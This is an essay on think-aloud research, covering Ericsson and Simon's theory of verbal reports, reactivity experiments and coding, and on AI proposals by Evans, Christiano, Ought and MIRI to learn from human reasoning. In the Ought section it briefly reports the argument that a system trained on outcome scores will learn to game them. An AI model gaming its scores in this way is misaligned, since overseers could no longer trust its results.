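# What think-aloud research implies for inferring human deliberation

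## What is a think-aloud record, and why train a machine on one?

A think-aloud protocol is a record of what a person says when asked to voice their thoughts while doing a task. Psychologists have used these records since the first half of the twentieth century to study how people solve problems. More recently, some AI researchers have wanted them, or records much like them, as training material. In the invented protocol below, the speaker is playing the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number once. The numbers are 2, 5, 7 and 8.

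> Two, five, seven, eight. Okay, eight threes are twenty-four, so can I get a three? Five minus two. Yes, but then I've still got the seven. Um. Seven and five is twelve, times two, twenty-four, no, now it's the eight left over. Right. Back to the three. Two, five, seven. Seven minus two is five, minus five, that's nothing. Oh. Five twos are ten, take away seven. Three. Times eight. Done.

The written answer is (5 × 2 − 7) × 8. The protocol also shows that the speaker settled early on making a three, left that plan after a near miss, and then came back to it. But the protocol is incomplete, since nothing before the "oh" shows how the speaker arrived at the ten.

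This is a concurrent report, which a person gives while doing the task. A retrospective report comes afterward. If asked a few minutes later how she did it, this speaker may well say that she needed a three to go with the eight and got it from ten minus seven, which is true but leaves out most of what happened. Van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg (1994) warn in *The Think Aloud Method*, a practical guide to the technique, that knowing the solution helps people reconstruct the steps that led to it, while the odd and fruitless steps tend to drop out. Both kinds of report belong to process tracing, the family of methods that record the steps on the way to a decision. The family also includes eye movements and response times, which show where a person looked or how long they took, but researchers have to guess what the person was thinking. A reasoning trace is any recorded sequence of intermediate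 thoughts, and a model trace is one produced by a language model.

### From introspection to computer programs

The first experimental psychologists collected a different kind of report, through introspection. Edward Titchener and others who practised it assumed that a trained observer could watch events in consciousness much as a biologist watches an animal, and Titchener held that these events were the proper subject of psychology. They accepted only experienced psychologists as observers, because they believed anyone else would miss or misdescribe what was there. But only the person doing the thinking could observe it, so when researchers disagreed about what happens during a judgement, nobody could go back and check. In response, the behaviourists of the 1930s banned theorising about any process that an outsider could not observe, except physiological ones.

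A few researchers carried on regardless. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess players think aloud in the 1940s, and he described the experts as refining a plan step by step, drawing on a large stock of specific concepts and principles. He and others like him made a seemingly minor change to the introspectionists' method by treating the words as the data, rather than the mental events themselves. Anyone could read the words, reread them and interpret them differently.

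Allen Newell and Herbert Simon then wrote their theories of problem solving as computer programs. Their General Problem Solver, which they described in 1961, compared its current position with the goal and looked for an operation that would shrink the difference. A program like that leaves a list of steps, and a researcher can lay the list beside a person's protocol and see where the two part company. By 1972 Newell and Simon were explaining protocols in fine detail from a theory of memory plus assumptions about what each person knew. (Simon and K. Anders Ericsson later worked out a general account of which thoughts people can report.)

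In the 1980s, the builders of expert systems, programs meant to perform at the level of a human specialist, began to use think-aloud protocols because interviews had worked poorly. Specialists asked to explain their work tended to leave out tricks and shortcuts, and they could not explain some of what they knew. So some engineers had specialists think aloud over real cases and wrote what they heard into the program. Van Someren and colleagues give an example from Ronald Hamel's study of architects designing a children's play facility. One architect considers a water tap, decides that it is not much to play with, sketches a tub, and then worries at length about the mess it will make in winter. The finished drawing would show the tub, but the protocol also includes the considerations for and against it, which a program could apply to the next design.

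That was already a way of training a machine on think-aloud records, by hand and one expert at a time. Cognitive scientists mostly gave the method up, in large part because of the handwork. Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) recount in *Scaling up the think-aloud method* that classic studies had one or a few participants because coding a transcript takes training and time, and that the field was moving to large samples. Their two coders needed an average of eight and a quarter hours each to code 50 attempts at the Game of 24.

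### Why AI researchers became interested

AI researchers' interest began with a shortage of data. Machine learning works best with many labelled examples, but some of the labels people most want are judgements that take hours. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) lists a jury's verdict, a doctor's advice after a thorough examination, and a researcher's rating of a paper after careful reading. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from Ought, a non-profit that took part in the work, estimates that a single label takes perhaps five hours of deliberation and research. A fast judgement takes about half a minute or less. Here, fast and slow judgements are the same person's answers to the same question after little time and after much more.

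There was also a safety motive. One way to keep a capable AI system in line with human wishes is to have it decide as a person would. Evans and colleagues point out that this holds promise only if the system imitates people's deliberate judgements, since imitating their snap reactions would reproduce the faults of those reactions. A system that made thousands of deliberate, human-like judgements a second might exceed human ability while people could still follow what it was doing.

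Reasoning traces look like a way around the shortage. A person who talks through a problem for five minutes produces one answer but dozens of steps. A system that learned which kinds of steps tend to follow which might continue after the person had stopped, and reach the answer they would have reached with another week. Evans and colleagues tried something easier, predicting slow answers with the help of quick ones, but they suggested that future work record the individual steps people take, either by having them spell out their reasoning or by logging their web searches. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of slides for a 2017 workshop, Evans had already named scratchpads and search histories as the data to collect.

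### Christiano, Ought and MIRI

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, proposed the most ambitious version of this idea. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, he assumes a very powerful prediction algorithm and asks how to turn it into a machine that does what he wants. His answer is to have the algorithm predict what he would say about a question after working on it for a few days, during which he could reason, write programs, run experiments and consult friends. He could also put any other question to an oracle, which would immediately give the answer he would have reached after spending the same few days on that question with access to the same oracle.

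J(Q) is the oracle's answer to question Q, and R[Q; J] is the answer Christiano would give to Q if he could consult J. J reflects his considered judgement when J(Q) = R[Q; J] for every Q, so that another round of reflection changes nothing. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists if its answers can be random. Christiano could use such an oracle to learn whether white wins from some chess position by asking it about the position after each possible white move. The oracle's answers depend in turn on its answers about the positions that follow, and so on until checkmate. The final answer is perfect, even though he never thinks about any one position for more than a few days.

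To build J, the machine keeps a log of questions and answers. It predicts the next answer in 99 cases out of 100. In the remaining case Christiano works out the answer himself, and it goes into the log. A predictor trained on random questions could score almost perfectly and still fail on every question that makes sense, because nearly all random questions are gibberish. He therefore has the machine draw its training questions from those it predicts he will ask while answering others. The log records questions and finished answers, so it is not a think-aloud protocol. A person's reasoning enters it only as the smaller questions he asks along the way. The scheme remains a definition and a sketch, since it still needs a predictor. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, a later proposal that came out of work with Christiano at OpenAI, similarly describes itself as "more of a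 research proposal than an algorithm".

Ought set out to build parts of this with ordinary people and existing software. In *Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace*, Stuhlmüller (2017) argued that training a system on conversations is flawed because transcripts leave out what a person giving advice may do between sentences, such as weigh evidence, do a sum or look up a definition. He proposed that helpers keep their notes in a shared outline, and that the system learn from pairs of the outline's state and the next change somebody made to it. He called these changes "cognitive actions". Of all the proposals, this one is closest to a concurrent report, though in writing instead of speech.

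Ought's main line of work became factored cognition, which *Factored Cognition* defines as breaking a sophisticated reasoning task into many small and mostly independent ones. Ought (2018) reported two prototype tools and only informal, single-user trials, and it shelved the work on slow judgements until factored cognition could supply the data. Ought (2022) made the broader case for supervising process instead of outcomes. For example, to judge whether iron supplements would help a particular person, a system could clarify the question, search for studies, check each one for randomisation, bias and a similar population, discard those that fail and summarise the rest. People would demonstrate each step or rate the machine's attempts, and those demonstrations and ratings would be the training record.

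Ought gave two arguments for this. For some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, outcomes come too late to train on, and a system that learns from outcome scores will eventually learn to game them. Ought also acknowledged that a developer can almost always improve a given score by training the whole system end to end, after which the separate steps lose their meaning, and that end-to-end systems had already outperformed the alternatives in vision and language. In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had spun off Elicit, its AI research assistant, as a public benefit corporation, with most of the staff and the intellectual property. The new company shares Ought's mission and, according to Ought's *Updates*, has raised $9 million in venture funding.

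The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, planned the most literal dataset of thoughts. Its Visible Thoughts Project (MIRI, 2021) asked writers for "dungeon runs", stories in which a player types actions and a dungeon master describes what happens next. Before each passage, the writer would set down what a dungeon master would be thinking, including what has just happened, what the player is probably wondering about, and where the tension lies. A full run would have about 1,000 steps, each with some 250 words of thoughts. It would total roughly 300,000 words and take a skilled author about two months. MIRI offered $20,000 apiece for the first ten runs and $1 million for a way of producing a hundred more. It would then retrain a language model to predict the next thought from the story so far, and the next passage from the story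 and the thought. If that worked, an observer could read the thoughts to see where the story was going, and edit a thought to change the story.

MIRI wanted thoughts that help to produce the text and ruled out explanations added afterwards. But the writers were composing thoughts for a reader and had time to revise, so their pages differ from what someone stuck on a puzzle mutters aloud. The project never reached the training stage. MIRI stopped recruiting writers in October 2023, and its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the project had closed. MIRI had not obtained the dataset or found someone who could build an organisation to produce it, and data that would have been useful in 2022 was no longer obviously useful in 2024.

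By 2025 language models routinely wrote out intermediate steps before answering, and they had learned to do so without the kind of collection MIRI wanted. The newer work on human think-aloud records is in cognitive science. Wurgaft and colleagues recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24 and had a language model code the transcripts, and *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) uses such records in the automated search for models of how people think. This research aims to explain human reasoning. The proposals to carry a person's reasoning further than the person did have closed, changed hands or never been carried out.

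### Three aims, and a fourth thing they are not

People who want to learn from human reasoning may want quite different things, and notation from Evans and colleagues helps to distinguish them. The notation represents a person's judgement as h(q, u, t), where q is the question, u the person and t the time. In their data, h is a probability between 0 and 1, and t has three values, for fast, medium and slow. The notation works equally well for a verdict or a choice, and for any length of time, but it leaves out the person's resources. An hour with a search engine and an hour without one are the same t, so comparisons across times make sense only if those resources stay fixed or the analyst keeps track of them.

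One aim is to predict a person's decision, that is, to estimate h(q, u, t) for the time the person actually takes. This doesn't require explaining their reasoning. For example, a lawyer who can forecast a jury's verdict from the jurors' ages and occupations has met this aim.

Reproducing the process behind the decision is harder. It means reproducing the sequence of steps that led from q to h(q, u, t), as Newell and Simon aimed to do. Van Someren and colleagues illustrate the difference with two psychology students solving a puzzle in which the ages of two parents and their son add up to 80, the parents are the same age, and each parent is twice as old as the son. Both students get the son's age right, but they may have reasoned differently, since one person may set up equations while another tries out numbers.

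The third aim is to predict the judgement after more time, that is, to estimate h(q, u, T) for some T much longer than t. This is extrapolation if the data cover only the shorter thinking. Christiano's scheme partly avoids this by training the machine on answers that actually took a few days, then chaining such answers together to approximate longer deliberation. This assumes that long thought divides into pieces of that size, and Ought's factored cognition relies on a similar assumption.

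Achieving one of these aims does not guarantee the others. Suppose the invented player's recording had stopped just before the "oh". The record might be complete and accurate up to that point, and a program might reproduce every step in it, but it would contain three failed attempts and no sign of five times two. Someone who knew only that most players solve this puzzle within three minutes could predict that she would solve it, but not how.

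All three aims concern what a person would conclude, which is separate from what the person ought to conclude, however large t becomes. In the Game of 24, arithmetic settles what a player ought to conclude. A player who gives up after three minutes, convinced that 2, 5, 7 and 8 cannot make 24, has made a false judgement. Most of the questions behind the AI proposals have no such check. Evans considered targeting the truth of a statement instead of somebody's slow judgement about it, but kept the judgement because the cases of real interest depend on preferences, which are not true or false.

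Christiano hopes to narrow the gap. He offers considered judgement as a stand-in for the "right" answer, but acknowledges that a four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, and that a wiser being might think the same of his. He replies that adults may have crossed a threshold that the child has not, because they know to ask how they should approach a question and, given a few days, can use the answer. He thinks there is a good chance of this but does not claim to have shown it. He also describes a worse possibility, which he thinks unlikely, in which reading a particular answer leads him to give that same answer to whatever question he is working on. An oracle that always returned this answer would satisfy J(Q) = R[Q; J] exactly but would be useless as a guide.

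## Which thoughts can people report?

Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that a psychologist who records speech needs a theory of how people produce it, just as a physicist who weighs something relies on at least a rudimentary theory of the balance. They proposed such a theory in the article, which they expanded into a book, *Protocol Analysis*, in 1984. For the 1993 revised edition, they updated the model in a new preface and reviewed a decade of newer studies.

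### From attention to speech

The theory starts from an ordinary picture of memory. The senses hold incoming information very briefly. Long-term memory holds an enormous amount more or less permanently, but storing or retrieving anything takes time. Short-term memory has room for only a few familiar patterns at once, perhaps four. A pattern can be large, so for someone who reads English, the word "architect" takes up one place rather than one for each of its nine letters. Whatever a person attends to goes into short-term memory, and Ericsson and Simon use "attended to", "heeded" and "stored in short-term memory" to mean roughly the same thing.

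While an item is in short-term memory, the person can use it for the next step of the task and can also say it. When attention moves on, newer items push it out. Some of these lost items leave a trace in long-term memory, and the person may be able to retrieve them later. So anyone who reports a thought is either reading it from short-term memory or retrieving it from long-term memory. If the information never entered short-term memory, the person can do neither, and anyone who answers anyway has to infer the answer, much as an onlooker would.

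An adult who adds 3 and 4 has the two numbers, the plus and then the 7 in short-term memory. The 7 comes straight from long-term memory, so there are no intermediate steps to report. But someone multiplying 17 by 45 might at different times hold the carried 3, the intermediate product 315 and finally 765 in short-term memory, and could say any of these aloud. Ericsson and Simon expect reports to include steps that last a second or two, but no finer detail.

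Recognition may take just 50 to 100 milliseconds, and only the result reaches short-term memory, so people can't say which features they recognised a friend by. Trying to recall a half-forgotten name is slower. Each association takes at least several hundred milliseconds, and the search can bring up cues and wrong names that the person can report.

Practice makes steps harder to report. Ericsson and Simon compare it with compiling a computer program, which typically makes the program run about ten times faster but leaves no intermediate results to inspect. A novice may therefore be able to describe steps that an expert cannot. Still, in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998), Ericsson and Simon report that expert performers voice planning, evaluation and reasoning when they think aloud, and that these thoughts contribute to their superior performance. Van Someren and colleagues advise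 choosing problems that are too hard for the participant to solve by routine.

### Three levels of verbalisation

The effort needed to put a thought into words depends on the thought's form and on what the researcher asks for. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization.

At Level 1 the thought is already in words, and the person says them aloud. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in their head may say "carry the 2", "fourteen" and "one forty four". At Level 2 the thought has some other form, and the person has to put it into words without adding anything. In a puzzle with sliding numbered tiles, a player who sees where a tile should go might say "Move 7 up".

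At Level 3, the person has to do something further with the thought before speaking. For example, drivers asked to call out every traffic hazard must keep checking whether what they notice counts as one. Explaining a thought is also Level 3. Some experimenters have required people to give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another.

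Ericsson and Simon use these levels to predict when a request to talk will change the thinking, an effect known as reactivity. Saying words that are already in short-term memory takes no extra room there, so Level 1 speech should not change the speed or order of thoughts. Finding words for an image takes time and some mental capacity. The person should go more slowly and leave some things unsaid, especially when the task gets demanding, but should still have largely the same thoughts in the same order. An explanation usually requires facts and connections that the person would not otherwise have attended to. Once these are in short-term memory, they can displace something else or lead to a new idea, and the person may solve the problem differently. But someone who was going to think of the reason anyway can state it with little effect on their thinking.

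The veridicality of a report, or how well it matches the person's actual thinking, should depend on when the person gives it and what they were asked. The best reports should come while the thought is still in short-term memory, or within moments of finishing a short task. After that, the person has to retrieve the thought from long-term memory. Ericsson and Simon estimated that storing a new pattern there takes eight to ten seconds, so a thought that lasted one second may leave nothing to retrieve. Someone who has just done thirty similar problems may also recall a thought from the wrong one. A general question, such as "How did you do these tasks?", also encourages people to fill in incomplete memories with their ideas about how such tasks should be done. Ericsson and Simon used these points to explain why the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had found people giving wrong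 reasons for their own behaviour.

Hypothetical questions, such as "What would you conclude if you had another week?", are even worse, because the person never had the thought and so cannot remember it. The answer may turn out to be right, but it is a prediction.

The theory is awkward to apply because predicting whether talking will disturb someone requires knowing what that person would have attended to in silence, and much of the evidence about that comes from what people say. Ericsson and Simon admit that this is "something of a bootstrap operation". They also suggest using a disturbance as a clue to how people do the task, but a defender of the theory who did this too freely could explain away any inconvenient result. To avoid this, researchers can decide which level applies from the instructions alone, before seeing any results, and then compare the talkers with a control group that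 does the same task silently.

### Speech as data

Ericsson and Simon treat think-aloud speech as they would treat response times or eye movements, as behaviour that a model of the person has to be able to produce. They explicitly decline to assume that what people say describes their mental processes correctly, or that it has "any privileged status as a direct observation".

Suppose a researcher asks people who have just solved a problem whether they used subgoals, that is, smaller aims on the way to the solution. A "yes" is weak evidence, because people could easily say it without consulting any memory of what they did. The evidence is stronger if the researcher asks which subgoals they used and they name one that fits the problem. It is stronger still if they mention such a subgoal unprompted, since nobody has hinted that there was one to find. Experimenters already reason this way when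 they ask people to state a solution instead of just raising a hand once they have it, because it is hard to see how anyone could state the solution without having found it.

The invented player of the Game of 24 said "Back to the three" and then tried the two, the five and the seven again. A model of her that never included the goal of making a three would be unlikely to produce those words followed by those attempts. If she had said afterwards that she always starts by looking for factors of 24, a model could produce that sentence from general knowledge about the puzzle, whatever she had actually done. So her passing remark is better evidence of her thinking than the later explanation would be, even though she wasn't trying to describe her thinking.

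### Collecting and coding a protocol

Most of the recommended procedure is meant to keep people from explaining themselves. Van Someren and colleagues suggest a plain instruction such as "Please keep talking out loud while solving the problem". They advise against "Tell me what you think", which people may hear as a request for their opinion. The setting should be quiet and comfortable, with a glass of water at hand. Assuring participants that their data will stay confidential also helps, because many people are embarrassed about how they really tackle problems.

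Participants then warm up on practice problems. One asks for the price of a bottle (25p) when the bottle and its wine cost £5 together and the wine costs £4.50 more than the bottle. If participants start analysing their own thinking, the experimenter explains the instruction again. Most people talk quite automatically within 15 minutes, and the guide recommends giving up on those who still can't. During the task, the experimenter speaks only when the participant goes quiet, and says only "Keep on talking". Staying quiet is hard for experimenters who know the subject and can see somebody going wrong, but asking "Why did you do that?" would prompt the kind of explanation that is likely to change what the person does next.

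Transcribing the recording can take ten times as long as the session. The typist, ideally someone other than the experimenter, keeps the false starts, marks the pauses and uses little punctuation. Punctuation can add an interpretation, as the question mark after "so can I get a three" does in the invented protocol.

Next the researcher divides the transcript into segments, roughly at the pauses between phrases, and coders label each one. The labels come from a model of the task and some idea of how each step would sound when spoken. Where possible, the coders have no stake in the result and see the segments in shuffled order. If they used the original order to interpret the segments, the researcher could no longer use the labels to test a theory about that order.

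Two people code the same material to see whether they agree. Raw agreement can mislead, so researchers use a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The expected agreement is calculated from how often each coder uses each label. Suppose one coder labels all 100 segments "calculation" and the other labels 99 of them that way. They agree on 99 per cent of the segments, but kappa is zero, because coders who use one label for nearly everything would agree that often by chance. Van Someren and colleagues ask for a kappa above 0.70.

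Researchers usually code problem-solving protocols using Newell and Simon's states and operators. A state is what the person knows about the problem at a given moment, and an operator is a step that turns one state into another. Usually more than one operator can apply to a state, so the possible states form a branching graph, and each attempt at a solution is a path through it. Here is the Game of 24 protocol coded this way.

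| Words | From | Operator | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| "eight threes are twenty-four, so can I get a three?" | A: 2, 5, 7, 8; make 24 | set a subgoal | B: 2, 5, 7; make 3, keep the 8 |
| "Five minus two" | B | 5 − 2 = 3 | C: 3, 7; the 7 is left over |
| "Seven and five is twelve" | A | 7 + 5 = 12 | D: 2, 8, 12; make 24 |
| "times two, twenty-four" | D | 12 × 2 = 24 | E: 8, 24; the 8 is left over |
| "Seven minus two is five" | B | 7 − 2 = 5 | F: 5, 5; make 3, keep the 8 |
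| "minus five, that's nothing" | F | 5 − 5 = 0 | G: 0; no three |
| "Five twos are ten" | B | 5 × 2 = 10 | H: 7, 10; make 3, keep the 8 |
| "take away seven. Three" | H | 10 − 7 = 3 | I: 3; subgoal met |
| "Times eight" | I | 3 × 8 = 24 | J: 24; solved |

Two branches leave A and three leave B, and the player runs into dead ends at C, E and G. A researcher could check whether a program that plays the game also aims for a three first, and whether it drops that plan and comes back to it at the same points. Coding even this short example takes some judgement. The player never says that she has given up on the three before she adds seven and five, so the coder has to infer it. Her remark a moment later, "Back to the three", supports the inference. The graph leaves out "Um" and "Oh".

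### Smagorinsky's objection

The effort to keep people from addressing a listener assumes that thinking can go on undisturbed while someone records it. The education researcher Peter Smagorinsky disputed this. In the *Review of Educational Research*, he criticised the idea that researchers can capture pure data without affecting how people develop. He drew on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who saw thinking as social and speech as a tool for developing it. In 1998 Smagorinsky applied the argument to think-aloud protocols. In a phrase his critics quote, he described putting thought into speech as a process in which thinking "reaches a new level of articulation". If so, the thinking in a protocol is partly a product of the recording session. He also worried that the experimenter and the participant might understand the task differently.

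In their reply, Ericsson and Simon conceded that explaining one's thinking to somebody else often changes performance, mostly for the better. People have to unpack their thoughts, find words the listener will understand and correct themselves as they go, and they tend to adopt more orderly methods because those are easier to explain. But Ericsson and Simon classed such speech as Level 3 and said that the protocols Smagorinsky had offered as evidence contained it. They complained that he had overlooked the thirty or so newer studies in their 1993 edition, which in their view showed that plain thinking aloud does not change the sequence of thoughts. They also cited Vygotsky against him, since Vygotsky had separated inner speech, which is fragmentary, from speech meant for others. They thought the social side of thinking lay mainly in what a person brings to the task, such as knowledge, skills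 and language acquired over a lifetime from people and books.

Smagorinsky (2006) recalled on a mailing list that he had found the reply surprisingly defensive, given how hard he had tried to honour their ideas while disagreeing with them. He continued to use the method. In *Thinking and Speech and Verbal Data* (2011), he says that he has used it frequently, but he does not claim that it is the best one for work in Vygotsky's tradition.

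Ericsson and Simon have the better argument that people can sometimes think aloud without changing their thinking, provided the experiments hold up. But the records that AI researchers have wanted, such as MIRI's dungeon runs and Stuhlmüller's shared outlines, are mostly written for other people to read. Ericsson and Simon themselves observe that many scientists regard writing as the most effective way to develop their thinking, because they can criticise and refine a written thought before showing it to anyone. Such records may therefore contain better thinking than the same people would have done in their heads, which is useful for getting good answers but a problem if the aim is to reproduce how people reason when left alone.

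Smagorinsky's worry about the task also applies more widely than Ericsson and Simon suggested in their reply. They called it unfounded for the tasks researchers had studied, in which people agree on what counts as doing well, so the task keeps everyone thinking about the same problem. That is true of choosing a chess move, but much less true of deciding whether a city should build a tram line, where one participant may be thinking about traffic and another about rents.

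### Contents without rules

Ericsson and Simon expect the record to be incomplete even when the player talks freely without explaining anything, because people fall silent when the task gets hard and some thoughts pass too quickly to report. The record contains only some of the things the person attended to, roughly in order. Van Someren and colleagues point out that it also leaves out the rules that lead from one of these things to the next, because people apply such rules without holding them in short-term memory.

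In the Game of 24 protocol, two different rules could explain why the player multiplied five by two. She may have worked backwards. She needed a three and had a seven to get rid of, so she looked for a ten and got it from five times two. Or she may have tried multiplying because subtraction had failed her twice. Both rules fit everything she said, but they could lead her to different steps in another game. Suppose the next numbers are 1, 7, 8 and 9, and she again wants a three to multiply by the eight. If she works backwards, she looks for a ten, adds nine and one to get it, and subtracts the seven to get three. If she tries multiplying, she gets nine from nine times one, and subtracting the seven leaves her with two.

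## Does thinking aloud change the thinking?

Ericsson and Simon predicted that plain thinking aloud would at most slow people down. To test this, researchers compare people who think aloud with a silent control group. If the two groups differ in how many answers they get right, talking has changed how people think. Talking may have changed their thinking even if the scores match, since people can reach the same answer by different routes.

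Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) reviewed earlier tests for reactivity in *The validity of verbal protocols*. In four of the seven experiments designed mainly to detect it, people who thought aloud took longer or finished fewer problems. In seven other experiments, researchers had checked for reactivity in passing and found none, but they had typically tested fewer people, and some had measured only accuracy or only speed. Russo and colleagues also worried that experimenters who found reactivity were dropping their studies instead of publishing them.

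### Four tasks, silent and aloud

For their own experiment, they recruited 24 students, who each attended five two-hour sessions. The first session was practice. In each of the other four, the student did one task, with 45 problems after a warm-up, under one set of instructions. The student worked in silence in one session, thought aloud in another, and in the remaining two worked in silence and then reported what they had been thinking.

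In one task, the students unscrambled five-letter anagrams such as GORRI (rigor). In another, they chose the gamble with the higher average payoff from a pair such as a 32 per cent chance of $6.90 and a 54 per cent chance of $4.30, which takes some mental multiplication. (The $4.30 gamble is better by about 11 cents.) They also added three three-digit numbers in their heads, column by column. An eye tracker detected any look back at a finished column, so they had to remember the digits they had already worked out. The last task was Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which the person picks the missing figure that completes the pattern in a grid.

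The theory gives no reason to expect trouble with the anagrams or the gambles, since people can say letters and numbers directly. Russo and colleagues thought trouble was more likely with the matrices, where people have to put shapes into words, and with the addition problems, where talking competes with remembering.

| Task | Accuracy when thinking aloud, compared with silence | Average time in silence | Average time thinking aloud |
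|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | 20 points higher | 33.8 seconds | 41.2 seconds (22% longer) |
| Mental addition | 14 points lower | 14.8 seconds | 15.9 seconds (7% longer) |
| Anagrams | no reliable change | 14.2 seconds | 20.4 seconds (44% longer) |
| Raven's matrices | no reliable change | 35.8 seconds | 38.4 seconds (7% longer) |

The times are for problems the students got right, and the slowing was statistically significant only for the gambles and the anagrams. Ericsson and Simon had warned about the kind of interference that reduced accuracy on the addition problems, but their theory doesn't predict the improvement on the gambles. Russo and colleagues were also surprised that accuracy on the matrices didn't drop, but the theory predicts only slower work there.

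Each accuracy figure comes from 270 problems but only six students, and different students added aloud and in silence. The analysis allowed for each student's overall performance, but not for a student being good at sums and bad at anagrams. Some of the 14-point drop could therefore reflect differences in how well the two groups could add. Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to rely on the theory alone to decide which tasks are unaffected by thinking aloud. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should run a silent control every time, at least until they had a list of tasks known to be unaffected.

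The researchers suggested four ways talking could change performance. It takes effort, which leaves less for the task. Hearing a number spoken may make it easier to remember. Talking may also help people notice a better method, and the benefit could add up across 45 problems. Finally, people may try harder when their mistakes are being taped.

Russo and colleagues thought people might have tried harder on the gambles when thinking aloud. Exact multiplication is tedious and shortcuts are tempting. Thinking aloud about the gambles was also the only one of sixteen combinations of task and reporting method in which accuracy and time both rose significantly. They attributed the addition result to the effort of talking. They called both explanations speculative because they had not tested them.

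If the talkers did better because someone was listening, silent thinking may not be the right standard. Russo and colleagues remark in a note that people thinking aloud for an experimenter may be about as motivated as people in at least some real situations, and perhaps more motivated than students solving problems silently in a laboratory. A doctor who expects to explain a diagnosis to a patient may think more like the talkers, though someone deciding privately how to vote may not.

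### Reports made afterwards

Asking people afterwards doesn't avoid reactivity, because they may work differently if they know the question is coming. When the students worked in silence but expected to report afterwards, their accuracy mostly shifted in the same direction as when they talked. They may have tried harder, or memorised a few steps so that they would have something to say.

Reports from memory were also less complete. Students who saw only their own answer while recalling how they had reached it averaged 4.6 statements per problem for the matrices, against 17.7 from students who thought aloud. For the addition problems, the averages were 7.6 and 10.1, and the gap was largest for early steps. Students who reported from memory gave 82 per cent fewer of these than students who thought aloud, but only 30 per cent fewer final steps.

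Other students saw the original problem again. For addition, they made 13.3 statements per problem, more than the talkers had made while adding. Anyone looking at a sum can work out how someone must have added it, so Russo and colleagues took the extra statements as a sign that students were reconstructing steps instead of remembering them. The steps for anagrams and matrices are harder to reconstruct, and there the students made only about half as many statements as the talkers. These results suggest fabrication but do not prove it. The talkers may have left steps out because they were busy adding, and there is no perfect record of the thinking to compare the reports with.

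In another version, students saw the problem with a replay of their own eye movements and had to explain why they had looked where they did. Russo and colleagues conceded that this wording invites people to theorise about themselves and advised readers to treat those reports sceptically.

### An average near zero

In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Plain thinking aloud had an average effect on performance of r = −.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If about half of all participants solve a problem, a correlation of that size means that roughly 48.5 per cent of those thinking aloud solve it, compared with 51.5 per cent of those working in silence. People who had to describe or explain their thinking did better than people who worked in silence.

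This is good evidence for the distinction between voicing thoughts and explaining them. Ericsson had a stake in the result, but he and Simon had committed to the distinction decades earlier, and the pooled data could have contradicted it. The evidence that talking is harmless on any particular task is weaker. In the 1989 experiment, the 20-point gain and the 14-point loss average to a three-point gain, and Russo and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy across all four tasks. Talking may still have helped a good deal with one task and hurt performance on another.

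A meta-analysis can avoid this mistake by sorting the studies by the factor that makes the difference, if the researchers know what it is. Fox and his co-authors checked whether mainly visual tasks gave a different result, and plain thinking aloud still had no effect. But that check would not have separated choosing between gambles from adding numbers, because both are arithmetic tasks.

The effect can also depend on who is talking. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, accept the general finding of the meta-analysis but describe an experiment in which thinking aloud improved older adults' performance on Raven's matrices by the equivalent of 11 IQ points. Younger adults did not improve, which fits what Russo and colleagues found with students. Thinking aloud did not affect how well participants learned word pairs, compared cubes or multiplied in their heads.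 The experimenters suspected that talking helped the older participants ignore irrelevant information, but found no evidence for this when they tested it.

In *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, Ali and Peebles (2013) found that thinking aloud impaired students' understanding of graphs, though the theory gives little reason to expect this. They had 60 psychology students interpret six line graphs, each relating three variables, such as maize yield, planting density and nitrogen. The graph stayed in view, so there was little to remember, and the instructions asked for thoughts without explanations. Students who studied each graph in silence and then said what they had understood interpreted more graphs correctly than students who thought aloud throughout.

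Ali and Peebles also tried to rule out other explanations. The silent students might have done better because they summed up for a listener, so one group thought aloud and then gave a summary. The experimenter's presence might have put the talkers off, so another group thought aloud alone. Both groups scored closer to the ordinary talkers than to the silent students. Ali and Peebles overstate their results when they say these "definitively" show reactivity, because each group had only 15 students and the follow-up tests established a difference only between the silent students and the ordinary talkers.

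Recent work has not settled the question. *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers’ self-efficacy* (2025) compares scores from two studies of student teachers, one of which used thinking aloud. The average scores on the shared items were 54 and 58 per cent, a gap small enough to be due to chance. But because these were separate studies, a difference between the samples could be hiding an effect of thinking aloud.

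In *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, Choi and Arguello (2026) had 44 university employees spend half an hour researching the link between gut bacteria and health, searching online, taking notes and thinking aloud. This task is much more like the work Ought wanted to record than solving an anagram is. Choi and Arguello then asked the participants how talking had affected them, and sorted the answers into 21 effects, 14 of them good. Some of the effects contradict each other. Five people said talking helped them focus, while three said it broke their focus. Four said it kept them on track, but one reported going off on more tangents. Another took the research more seriously "so I didn't sound stupid", which is the kind of extra effort that Russo and colleagues suspected was behind the results with gambles.

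There was no silent control, so participants compared what they did with a guess about what they would have done in silence. Ericsson and Simon had warned against asking such hypothetical questions. Still, if even some of these accounts are right, opposite effects can cancel out in averages across people, just as they can in averages across tasks.

### The same score by another route

Saying "Back to the three" might make the Game of 24 player stick with that plan longer than she would have in silence. She may solve the puzzle either way, in which case her score would not show the difference. Similarly, one of Choi and Arguello's participants said that talking had made them choose a path and stick to it.

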